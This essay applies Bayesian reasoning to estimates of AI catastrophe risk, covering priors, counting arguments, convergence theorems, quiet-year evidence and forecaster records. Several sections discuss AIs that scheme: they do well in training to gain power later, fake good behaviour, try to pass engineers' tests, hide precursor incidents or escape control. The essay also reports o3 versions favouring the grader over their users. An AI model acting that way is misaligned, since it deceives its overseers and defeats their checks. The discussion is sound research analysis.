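People who disagree about AI often end up arguing over which side has to make its case. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) reposts a summary of Cowen's view that those who think AI will destroy humanity need to argue for it more convincingly. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio put the burden on the other side in 2023, when he asked people to convince him that he shouldn't worry and said that nobody had. The quotation appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Bengio may just have meant that he already had strong reasons to worry, and Cowen that the arguments he had heard were poor, and people can discuss both of these as claims about the evidence.

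A burden of proof, though, generally determines what to do when neither side has proved its case, not what to believe. A court may have to acquit a defendant whom the judge thinks 80% likely to be guilty. A regulator who doesn't believe that most new drugs are dangerous can still demand proof that a drug is safe before anyone sells it. Governments that put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% could demand similar proof from AI companies if they thought the stakes high enough. But someone who treats survival or doom as the default when forming a credence is giving it a high prior, and needs a reason for that prior.

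A more radical position is that nobody may assign a probability to doom. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, attributes to two speakers the view that valid probabilities require earlier occurrences and known mechanisms. If that is right, sceptics can't call doom improbable either. Huemer argues that such a requirement would also make it impossible to learn from evidence. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is P(H and E) divided by P(E). If claims about the world have no probabilities before the evidence arrives, neither number exists, so no evidence can make H probable or improbable. His argument applies to people who say that prior probabilities are entirely undefined, but not to those who start with a range of them.

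## Counting arguments about the goals an AI might have

The principle of indifference also underlies a common argument about the goals an advanced AI would have. An AI could have an enormous range of goals. Most would be easier to achieve with power and resources that people now control, and few involve caring about people. A trained AI will therefore probably have a goal that puts it in conflict with humanity.

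The simple form of this argument ignores training. Almost every arrangement of car parts fails to make a car, but engineers don't assemble cars at random. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses this comparison to explain why counting all possible goals shows little, and examines a better argument that counts only the goals of AIs that would do well in training.

### The strict count and the hazy count

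Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, in many small steps that improve its performance on a set of tasks. A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, is an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. If training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins, four kinds of AI could do well:

- one that wants gold coins
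- one that wants something that nearly always comes with gold coins
- one that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which wants something else in the long run and collects coins so that it will be in a position to get it

The first three need fairly specific goals. A schemer could want as many paperclips or staples as possible, or happiness for all time, and each goal would give it the same reason to collect coins now. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training. The argument assumes that scheming is a good strategy, which Carlsmith thinks may be false. For example, training might keep changing an AI's goals even while it behaves as training rewards.

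According to the strict counting argument, every possible AI that would do well in training is equally likely to result, and most of these AIs are schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith doubts that they are all equally likely. Suppose Bob went out to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob much prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Similarly, training may favour one kind of AI over another, however many possible AIs there are of each kind.

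Training might select against scheming even if scheming goals vastly outnumber the others. In Carlsmith's invented example, there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each training step can at least halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps could offset this ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps must select against schemers in particular. If a schemer and an honest AI earn the same reward, reward alone doesn't favour either. Carlsmith expects some difference in reward, because a schemer has to spend effort working out how to please its developers and looking for chances to escape, which could make it worse at its tasks.

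Carlsmith is instead persuaded by what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good account of why training would avoid them. The number of goals matters to this argument but doesn't determine a probability. For example, an AI might also do well in training because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but Carlsmith gives this little weight because so few goals lead to it. He admits that the argument is informal, and that he may find it convincing partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

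Carlsmith's credence in scheming is about 25%, conditional on developers using standard methods to train an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. This credence could only be one step among several in an estimate of AI catastrophe, because scheming is not itself a catastrophe.

### A count that predicts memorising

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A network can do well in training by learning a general pattern or by memorising the answers. A network that has learned the pattern must also answer new questions correctly, while one that has memorised can answer them in any way, so there are far more ways to memorise. By the logic of the strict count, training should almost always produce networks that overfit, meaning that they fail on new questions.

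Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. Counting numbers with leading zeros, there are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each. The network trains on only 992 questions. The number of ways to answer all the questions while getting those 992 right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Fewer than one in 10^184,000,000 of these get even half of the new questions right. If training picked one at random, success on new questions would be practically impossible, yet trained networks do succeed.

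Networks can overfit. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on other data. Ordinary training avoided these bad solutions, even though their parameters were often close to those of networks that worked well.

The parody refutes the strict argument by showing that training can strongly favour a tiny minority of the possibilities. Belrose and Pope think it refutes the hazy argument too, because there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. They conclude that people should have a very low credence, perhaps 0.1% or less, that scheming will arise by itself.

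That figure needs more support than the parody provides. Moving from 25% to 0.1% would take evidence about 333 times as likely without scheming as with it. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but isn't in itself evidence of that strength. Belrose and Pope offer some direct evidence. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. The strength of this evidence still has to be worked out.

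### Replies to the parody

Carlsmith replied that it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before anyone had seen how large networks behave. Many researchers did expect it. A prior can be reasonable even if later evidence goes against it, and much of the evidence about scheming has yet to be gathered.

He also questioned how far the evidence about overfitting applies to scheming. If Bob plays golf in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses, we learn something about his taste in leisure but little about his taste in food. Networks would do well on new addition problems if training favoured whatever people intend, but they would also do well if it only favoured simple patterns. A preference for simple patterns might make schemers more likely, because their goals can be very simple. The success of ordinary networks is therefore evidence against scheming only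 if it comes from some feature of training that also makes schemers less likely.

A reader of the essay objected that networks avoid overfitting because people worked hard to find methods that prevent it. Without those methods, the reader argued, people should have expected overfitting, and nobody has yet established methods for preventing scheming. The objection is partly right. Belrose and Pope point out that larger networks usually do better on new data, but this depends on adjusting the training settings to the network's size. But Goldstein's team had to make a special effort to produce networks that failed so badly. The comparison also leaves out one reason for concern about scheming, which is that a schemer would try to pass engineers' tests, whereas engineers can detect overfitting by testing a network on new data.

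Other critics, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, replied that the parody is wrong to count possible sets of answers, because many different programs can give the same answers. Suppose a program has 100 bits. If storing the training answers takes 50, the other 50 can be set in any way, so 2^50 programs memorise. If a rule for addition takes only 20 bits and the remaining 80 do nothing, 2^80 programs add. The programs that add outnumber the memorisers by about a billion to one, so counting programs correctly predicts success on new problems.

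The parody therefore doesn't refute counting programs, but this way of counting no longer guarantees that schemers are the majority. The program for an AI that will scheme for almost any goal can leave the goal to chance, which saves bits, but it must also include the machinery for scheming. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that this machinery adds few bits, because any very powerful AI will be able to plan and deceive anyway. Another asked what the counting still contributes once simpler possibilities get more weight. Nobody can yet do the calculation for a real network, whose parameters don't work much like the bits of a short program.

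Huemer's rule is to apply indifference only to the facts that explain the others. The rule does not justify indifference about an AI's goal, even if the goal explains the AI's behaviour, because how developers trained the AI explains the goal. Without that further explanation, one could use the rule to defend being indifferent about the AI's goal but not about its answers to addition problems. Belrose and Pope reject this defence for a different reason, which is that they think describing an AI's goal only summarises its behaviour. Carlsmith replied that people's goals do seem to explain what they do, as when someone books a flight to New York because they want to go there.

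### Weighting the goals

What a forecaster needs is the probability that a given training process produces each kind of goal. The probability of a schemer is then the sum over all scheming goals:

P(schemer | training) = number of scheming goals × average probability that training produces any one of them

The strict argument supplies the first factor and assumes the second is the same for schemers as for other AIs. In the following invented example, 1,000 goals would do well in training, and 990 of them lead to scheming. Each row uses a different assumption about how strongly training favours the other ten.

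| How likely each non-scheming goal is, compared with each scheming goal | Probability of a schemer |
| --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 99% |
| 10 times as likely | 91% |
| 10,000 times as likely | 1% |

Training favours honest AIs in both of the last two rows, and both rows are coherent, yet a schemer is very likely in one and very unlikely in the other. Assigning equal probability to Carlsmith's four kinds of AI would make a schemer 25% likely. This happens to match his own estimate, which he reached by weighing many arguments.

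Evidence can help a forecaster choose between the weightings. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the last two rows 50% credence, which implies about 46% credence in scheming. They then learn of an experiment whose result was four times as likely under the last row as under the one above it. Their credence in the last row rises to 80% and their credence in scheming falls to about 19%, even though the number of possible goals hasn't changed.

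### Evidence about what training favours

Some experiments show that the weighting is sensitive to the details of training. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites work by Langosco and colleagues on an AI that played a video game. In training, the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of to the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. A vast number of strange goals would also have fitted the new training games, but the AI learned the intended one. The experiment supports the worry that training can instil the wrong goal, but it also counts against treating all the goals that fit the training as equally likely.

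More recent work tries to measure what training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for working out which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which an AI is rewarded for successful attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach, using an equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a separate trait spread when it tended to accompany good quality and declined when it tended to accompany poor quality. A trait that never appeared in any attempt could not spread or decline.

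A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an AI thinks about how its work will be graded in 10% of its attempts. These succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. If the next version of the AI copies only the successful attempts, the share with this habit becomes

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 11.8%

This has the same form as Bayes' theorem. Each round multiplies the odds of finding the habit in an attempt by 60/50, or 1.2, so the habit appears in about half of all attempts after 12 rounds. If it had started in one attempt in a million, reaching half would have taken about 76 rounds. The outcome depends on how common the habit is at the start and how much it helps, and the number of possible goals behind it doesn't enter the calculation.

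Developers can influence where a trait starts. Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns from a huge body of text, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the descriptions of AI in this text affect how aligned the model turns out to be. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

The variety of training tasks may matter too. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. This is because an AI can try to please its grader in every task, so that strategy can be reinforced more often than a skill that is useful in only one. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still end up dominant if the training was varied enough.

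A forecaster who accepts this should give more weight to AIs that want reward, which Carlsmith counts as non-schemers. That could lower the probability of scheming without making AI much safer. Carlsmith notes that an AI that only wants reward might still fake good behaviour, or even try to escape human control, if that earned it more reward.

Tests on real models have given mixed results. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions more often did what the grader wanted. The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The difference might come from the models, their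 training or how the tests were run. Until someone finds out which, the o3 result is better evidence about AIs trained like o3 than about trained AIs in general.

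## Whether evidence can override the prior

An experiment on what training favours gives a forecaster at most a likelihood ratio, which they still have to multiply by their prior odds. The table shows the results for four people who have different priors but agree on the strength of the evidence.

| Credence in a catastrophe beforehand | After a likelihood ratio of 10 | After a likelihood ratio of 100 | After a likelihood ratio of 1,000 |
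| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

A likelihood ratio of 10 is strong evidence, but it raises a probability of 0.1% only to about 1%. It also widens the gap between the top and bottom rows from 50 percentage points to 90. The person who started at 50% still has odds 999 times as high as the person who started at 0.1%, however, because the evidence always multiplies both people's odds by the same number. Pruss (2012) points out that priors wash out only to the extent that people's credences have come close to 0 or 1, which may not happen even after a lot of evidence.

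The sceptic and the pessimist described earlier, at 0.01% and 99%, are further apart still. To reach 50%, the sceptic would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The pessimist would need evidence about 99 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is.

### What the convergence theorems show

Many Bayesians reply that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, considers repeated trials, such as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, where the order of heads and tails doesn't affect a person's credences. Such a person should be very sure that enough tosses will make them nearly certain of the bias, to within a small margin. But this confidence can be misplaced if they give zero probability to a range of values that includes the true bias. No evidence can raise that probability, because zero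 times any likelihood ratio is zero.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people with different priors. Suppose that both see the same evidence, that it accumulates without limit and eventually settles every question they have credences about, and that neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Each of them must then be certain that their credences will merge. If P_n and Q_n are their credences after n observations, this means that

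the largest value of |P_n(A) − Q_n(A)|, for any event A, shrinks towards 0

Two people can disagree enormously and still agree about what is possible. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that credences of 1% and 99% in an event are compatible with this condition, while credences of zero and one in a million are not. But the condition must hold for every event, including infinitely detailed ones, and they argue that rationality doesn't require it. They also prove that under a somewhat weaker condition, a person must be certain only that the two will either reach consensus or polarize.

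The theorem gives no rate at which opinions merge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but they still differ by 23 points on some events, such as the long-run share of heads falling below a certain value. In a second simulation with 80 coins, the largest disagreement after 2,000 tosses still averaged 30 points. Opinions merged most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the optimist had thought such coins extremely improbable.

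The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the two people's opinions might never merge, since the theorem only shows that both must be certain that they will. The philosopher Gordon Belot has criticised Bayesian theory as immodest. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) replies with a different idea of modesty, that rival opinions should respond to new facts in a way that resolves disputes.

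For AI catastrophe, the hardest condition to meet is that the evidence settles the question. Someone who hears only whether a coin landed heads or tails, for example, never learns whether it is a nickel or a dime, however many flips they hear about. Only events through the end of 2100 are guaranteed to show whether AI causes a catastrophe by then, and at that point a forecast is no longer useful.

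### What quiet years show

People have been building AI for decades without a catastrophe. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of twenty years without one is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. If there is no risk, the chance is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.82, and someone who gave the two hypotheses 50% each should lower the first to 45%. Reaching a ratio of 0.1 would take about 229 years without a catastrophe. Higher risks are easier to rule out. If the risk is 10% a year, the ratio after twenty such years is 0.12.

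Most people who worry about AI don't think past systems could have caused a catastrophe, and expect the danger to begin once AI passes some threshold of power. Quiet years before that threshold are equally likely under this view and under the view that AI is safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and those years, like the record of safe but weak systems discussed earlier, can't favor either view. In the next table, a person starts with equal credence in three hypotheses and then learns of twenty quiet years in which AI did not reach the threshold.

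| Hypothesis | Chance of twenty quiet years | Credence before | Credence after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is never dangerous | 100% | 33% | 47% |
| AI carries a 10% risk every year from the start | 12% | 33% | 6% |
| AI carries a 10% yearly risk, but only above the threshold | 100% | 33% | 47% |

The quiet years nearly eliminate the hypothesis that AI was dangerous all along, and the person's overall credence in some danger falls from 67% to 53%. But their credence that AI will become dangerous above the threshold rises. Once AI passes the threshold, quiet years count against this hypothesis too. Forecasters should therefore say in advance where they think the threshold is. Otherwise, they could move it after every quiet year and never lose confidence in the hypothesis.

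Survival is arguably evidence about extinction risk, even though nobody could observe the alternative. A person who formed credences twenty years ago could have planned how to respond to being alive today, which was less likely if the risk was 1% a year. Conditionalizing on survival gives the same ratio of 0.82. Philosophers disagree about how to treat evidence that only survivors can have, but the problem hardly arises for catastrophes that leave most people alive.

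### Views that fit the same facts

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, generalizes the point about quiet years into an argument against precise estimates. It calls a probability canonical if, given the evidence, it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks. The probability of a large asteroid hitting Earth is canonical, because routine observations of orbits lead every reasonable framework to a similar estimate. The essay argues that the probability of AI catastrophe isn't canonical, and that present evidence only confines it to a wide range.

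The essay takes its examples of frameworks from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without it. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which people welcome an incoming asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. The essay doesn't claim to describe either man's full position, and it notes that Bostrom's own analysis considers every risk from 1% to 99%.

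According to the essay, both frameworks predicted the history of AI so far equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1 and their prior odds stay the same. It adds that even "a thousand years" of safe AI would not outweigh the priors.

News may also move the two sides in opposite directions. In the essay's example, a new AI model finds many software flaws that attackers could exploit. People in Yudkowsky's framework conclude that AI's abilities are outrunning human control. People in Bostrom's framework might see a warning that will make governments act in time. If both sides start at a 10% probability of catastrophe, and the news has a likelihood ratio of 2 for the first side and two thirds for the second, they end up at 18% and 7%.

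Neither side has to be irrational, as with the black balls drawn from a bag. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts estimate the chance that a party will win an election, then learn who won each party's primary. One expert thinks the party chose its weaker candidate and drops from 42% to 33%, while the other thinks it chose its stronger one and rises from 58% to 67%. Evidence polarizes two people in this way exactly when its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower credence and above 1 for the other.

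These different ratios come from the priors. A sufficiently precise hypothesis fixes the probability of each observation, so everyone who understands it should agree on those probabilities. But "catastrophe" covers many precise hypotheses. Someone who mainly fears a sudden disaster after years of calm will expect different news before a catastrophe than someone who mainly fears a series of worsening accidents. When people disagree about what the news means, it is often because they already disagreed about which kinds of catastrophe were likely.

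The essay models the gap between the two sides' log-odds as a random walk. Suppose their odds differ by a factor of about 1,000, and each piece of news either doubles or halves that factor. If 40% of the news widens the gap, closing it takes about 50 pieces of news on average. If 49% does, closing it takes about 500, and if more than half does, the gap may never close.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem limits how far this argument goes. Two people who meet its conditions must be certain that their credences will eventually merge, even if some news first drives them apart. They can expect permanent polarization only if the evidence never settles the question or one of them gave zero probability to a possibility the other takes seriously. The essay mentions the zero-probability case in a footnote, but few people would say that the other side's story is strictly impossible.

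### Testing the argument

The claim about a thousand years is wrong for many of the views people hold. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of a thousand years without one is about 1 in 23,000. At 5% a year, it is about 1 in 2 × 10^22. Anyone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone within a few decades would have to abandon that view long before the thousand years were up. The claim holds only for views on which AI might stay below the dangerous threshold for the whole period.

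The essay is much closer to the truth about the next few years. The pessimist described earlier gives catastrophe a 40% chance by 2030 and a 99% chance by 2100. If no catastrophe has happened by the end of 2030, and the pessimist learns nothing else, their credence in catastrophe by 2100 falls only to 98.3%. The sceptic's falls from 0.01% to 0.0099%.

A commenter on the essay objected that people don't need past catastrophes to estimate the risk of a new one. If intelligent aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor saw one the size of the Moon heading straight for them, they could use ordinary physics to work out what would happen. Similarly, the commenter argued, everyday knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics already bears heavily on what AI will do. People who argue about doom appeal to models of how the world works, and others can check those models against everything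 else they know.

The essay's author replied that the aliens already know how meteors behave, whereas people disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe or remain safe. If a theory of doom and a theory of safety both predict all the present facts about algorithms and politics, those facts can't help anyone choose between them, however many there are.

This is true, but it applies to the aliens as well. Someone could propose that gravity will work normally until the meteor is a day away and then stop. The proposal fits every observation so far as well as ordinary physics does, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. The aliens can ignore the proposal only because its prior probability is tiny. AI is different because informed people give substantial prior probability to several theories that disagree about the outcome.

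The author's reply also assumes that the theories predicted the present facts equally well, which the essay doesn't show. People with different views of AI often expect different things about ordinary matters, such as how reliably training produces the behaviour that developers want, or how companies act when safety costs them money. Some of these expectations have already proved more accurate than others. Such evidence may not be enough to bring most reasonable people close to agreement. The commenter thinks that a perfect reasoner could settle the question using what is known today, but that would be little help to people who can't do the reasoning.

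### Simplicity depends on the language

Some philosophers propose favouring simpler hypotheses, which requires a measure of simplicity. A common measure is the length of the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis, where each extra bit halves the hypothesis's prior probability. The essay's objection is that this length depends on the programming language.

Suppose a theory on which AI is very dangerous takes 100 bits to state in one language, and a theory on which it is fairly safe takes 110. In another language, the lengths are reversed. The odds in favour of the dangerous theory are 1,024 to 1 in the first language and 1 to 1,024 in the second. If the risk of catastrophe is 90% on the dangerous theory and 5% on the safe one, someone using the first language puts the total risk at 89.9%, while someone using the second puts it at 5.1%.

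A theorem limits how large such differences can be. Translating from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the hypothesis. But the differences can still be large. In the example, translation adds at most 10 bits in each direction, and the odds differ by a factor of about a million.

The essay describes the number of bits needed to translate between the two frameworks as "massive" and concludes that their priors can differ just as much. That is possible, but the size of the translation doesn't show that they do. If translation adds 1,000 bits to both theories, their relative probability stays the same. It changes only if translation adds more bits to one theory than to the other, and nobody has measured this for theories about AI. The calculation also assumes that almost all the prior probability belongs to the two extremes. The essay suggests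 that a change of language would shift moderate theories too, but doesn't show why they should all become simpler or more complicated together.

Coherence doesn't require anyone to prefer simple theories. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) instead judges priors by whether the resulting posteriors converge to the truth, and argues that this approach is crucial to a Bayesian case for preferring simpler theories in statistics and machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a common worry that rules of this kind concern the long run and may not constrain what people believe now. Two priors could both lead to the truth eventually and still imply very different risks for this century.

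The essay also argues that no finite stretch of history can confirm a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential, because "permanent" means that people never recover. A computer program that sorts simulated futures into doom and survival has to decide after a finite stretch, so it will misclassify some of them. Two people who write different programs may therefore estimate the probabilities of different events. This is a serious problem for some definitions of existential catastrophe, but not for an event such as AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, which survivors could check.

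### Observations that would separate the views

The essay recommends that rival camps look for precursors, events that both expect to happen before any catastrophe. Its example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Both camps must also agree in advance on how observing a precursor should change their credences, or they will argue about what it means.

Suppose they agree that such an incident has a 60% chance of happening within ten years if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 12, which raises a 1% estimate of catastrophe to about 11%. If ten years pass without an incident, the ratio is 0.42, which lowers a 50% estimate to 30%. But a dangerous AI might hide what it was doing. If half of all such incidents would go unnoticed, ten years without a report would lower the 50% estimate only to 42%.

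When two camps read the same news in opposite ways, they can often find a further prediction on which they differ. People who find the discovery of software flaws reassuring expect governments to respond to it. Suppose this camp assigns a 70% chance to binding new rules within two years, while the worried camp assigns 20%. If governments adopt such rules in that time, the likelihood ratio is 3.5 in favour of the reassured camp's view. If they don't, it is about 2.7 in favour of the worried camp's view.

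Threshold views are the hardest to test because people who hold them may expect nothing unusual until it is too late. The most useful evidence then concerns the reasons for expecting a threshold. For example, researchers can check whether methods that control weaker AI systems still work on stronger ones. If the methods fail gradually, people may get a warning, but if they work perfectly up to the threshold and then fail, earlier tests will reveal little.

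### What a sensitivity analysis should vary

Forecasters can show how much of an estimate comes from the prior by repeating the calculation with different priors. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) do this in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, which examines whether AI systems are conscious. Their main calculation starts from a prior of one in six, and they repeat it with priors of 10%, 50% and 90%, including two versions of the 50% prior, one held more firmly than the other.

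Shiller and colleagues also varied the strength of the evidence. Their model sorts each piece of evidence into one of nine categories, from overwhelming support to overwhelming evidence against, and they reran it with only five. The overall patterns were similar, but some large changes shrank. On one theory of consciousness, the probability that humans are conscious fell from about 80% to about 40%. They regard the direction and size of the evidence as more robust than the final probabilities, but in this test the direction held up much better than the size.

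Anyone analyzing the risk of AI catastrophe should vary the prior and the likelihood ratios together and consider whether pieces of evidence overlap. The following example uses three worrying reports.

| Assumption about the three reports | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 | 21% | 75% | 96% |
| Independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 3% | 27% | 77% |
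| All describe a single finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 | 3% | 25% | 75% |

For someone who starts at 10%, treating three accounts of one finding as independent triples the final estimate. The choice of hypotheses can matter just as much. Years without a catastrophe are evidence against the hypothesis that AI is already dangerous, but not against the hypothesis that it becomes dangerous only after a later threshold. Forecasters should therefore test how their estimates change when they add or remove hypotheses, especially those with a threshold. If they publish their likelihood ratios along with their final estimates, readers who accept the ratios but start from a different prior can calculate their own estimates.

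## Updating on news of AI capabilities and incidents

To find the likelihood ratio for a piece of AI news, a forecaster has to estimate how probable the news was if a catastrophe is coming and how probable it was if one isn't. People often consider only the first probability. An alarming incident may fit a catastrophe scenario well, but it is no reason for more worry if it was just as likely with no catastrophe coming.

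Both probabilities are of hearing the news, not of the event happening. The public learns of an accident at an AI company only if somebody notices it and decides to publish it. A month without reports may therefore mean that nobody was looking for accidents, and a worrying report may come from a company that is unusually careful.

Forecasters should also update only on the part of the news they didn't already expect. Suppose someone is nearly sure that a stronger model will come out this autumn, with a probability of 98% if a catastrophe is coming and 95% if not. Its release has a likelihood ratio of 1.03, which raises a 10% credence in catastrophe to 10.3%. If the autumn passes without a release, the likelihood ratio is 0.4, and the credence falls to 4.3%.

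Real news is often partly expected. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, tracks how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before models fail more than 20% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began its eighth wave of questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. An expert with the median view already expected a record of about this size by the end of the year, so they should update on its coming more than seven months sooner, not on the whole jump from 1.5 hours.

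When a second piece of news arrives, its likelihood ratio has to take the first as known:

ratio for both = ratio for the first × [P(second | first, H) / P(second | first, not-H)]

If the second item only repeats the first, the two probabilities in the brackets are equal and the forecaster's credence should not change.

### When powerful AI arrives and how dangerous it is

Much AI news is about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and says little about what it will do. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe in question, then

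P(catastrophe by the deadline) = P(powerful AI by then) × P(catastrophe by then | powerful AI by then)

Someone who gives powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving by the deadline, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it does, has a total risk of catastrophe from powerful AI of 3%. News of rapid progress that raises the 30% to 90% raises the total to 9%. Certainty that powerful AI is coming by the deadline would raise it only to 10%. A higher estimate would require news that powerful AI is more dangerous than the person thought, such as evidence that developers can't control their strongest systems.

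Raising the probability of powerful AI from 30% to 90% requires news that is 21 times as likely if powerful AI is coming as if it isn't. The same news is only about 3.2 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, because powerful AI also arrives, safely, in many of the worlds without a catastrophe. A forecaster who applied the ratio of 21 directly to catastrophe would raise its probability from 3% to 39% instead of 9%.

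The 10% ceiling assumes that the risk doesn't depend on when AI arrives. Suppose AI carries a 20% risk if it arrives early, because people have less time to prepare, and a 5% risk if it arrives late. Someone who assigns a 10% probability to early arrival and 20% to late arrival has a total risk of 3%, as before. If news of fast progress raises those probabilities to 60% and 30%, the total risk becomes 13.5%. The news now affects the estimate of danger as well as timing, and the ceiling is 20%, the risk if AI is certain to arrive early.

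The experts on the panel seem to think about risk in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists in the ninth wave agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. The experts' median probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If someone accepts both figures and treats these as the only two scenarios, their risk estimate rises from 2.2% to 4.6% when their credence in rapid progress rises from 30% to 90%.

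AI models now make conditional forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that collects forecasts from four leading models and updates them as events change. On 10 September 2026, the models' median probability of a catastrophe on this scale by 2030 was 0.47%. The models also predicted what the top score on an index of AI capabilities would be six months later. Conditional on a score at the 75th percentile of each model's own prediction, the estimated risk by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, at roughly 0.67%.

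Such a figure sets the size of an update before the news arrives. Someone who accepts the figure and then triples their estimate when a model gets that score should be able to say what else they learned.

### How forecasters have done on AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known outcomes. Four of these were about AI results that were higher or came sooner than most participants had expected: scores on three tests of language models (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and a gold-medal performance by AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

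| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results was between 2.2 and 3.7 times as likely on the experts' view of AI progress as on the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, these ratios could be multiplied to give a combined ratio of about 65. Because all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, the combined ratio is probably closer to the individual ratios than to 65.

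*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a case similar to the tournament, an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both guessed too low at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

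The forecasters did not underestimate every technology. In the tournament, both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to their views on the long-run danger. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, so they measure understanding of AI only roughly. Even so, they don't show that either the worried or the unworried forecasters have the better record.

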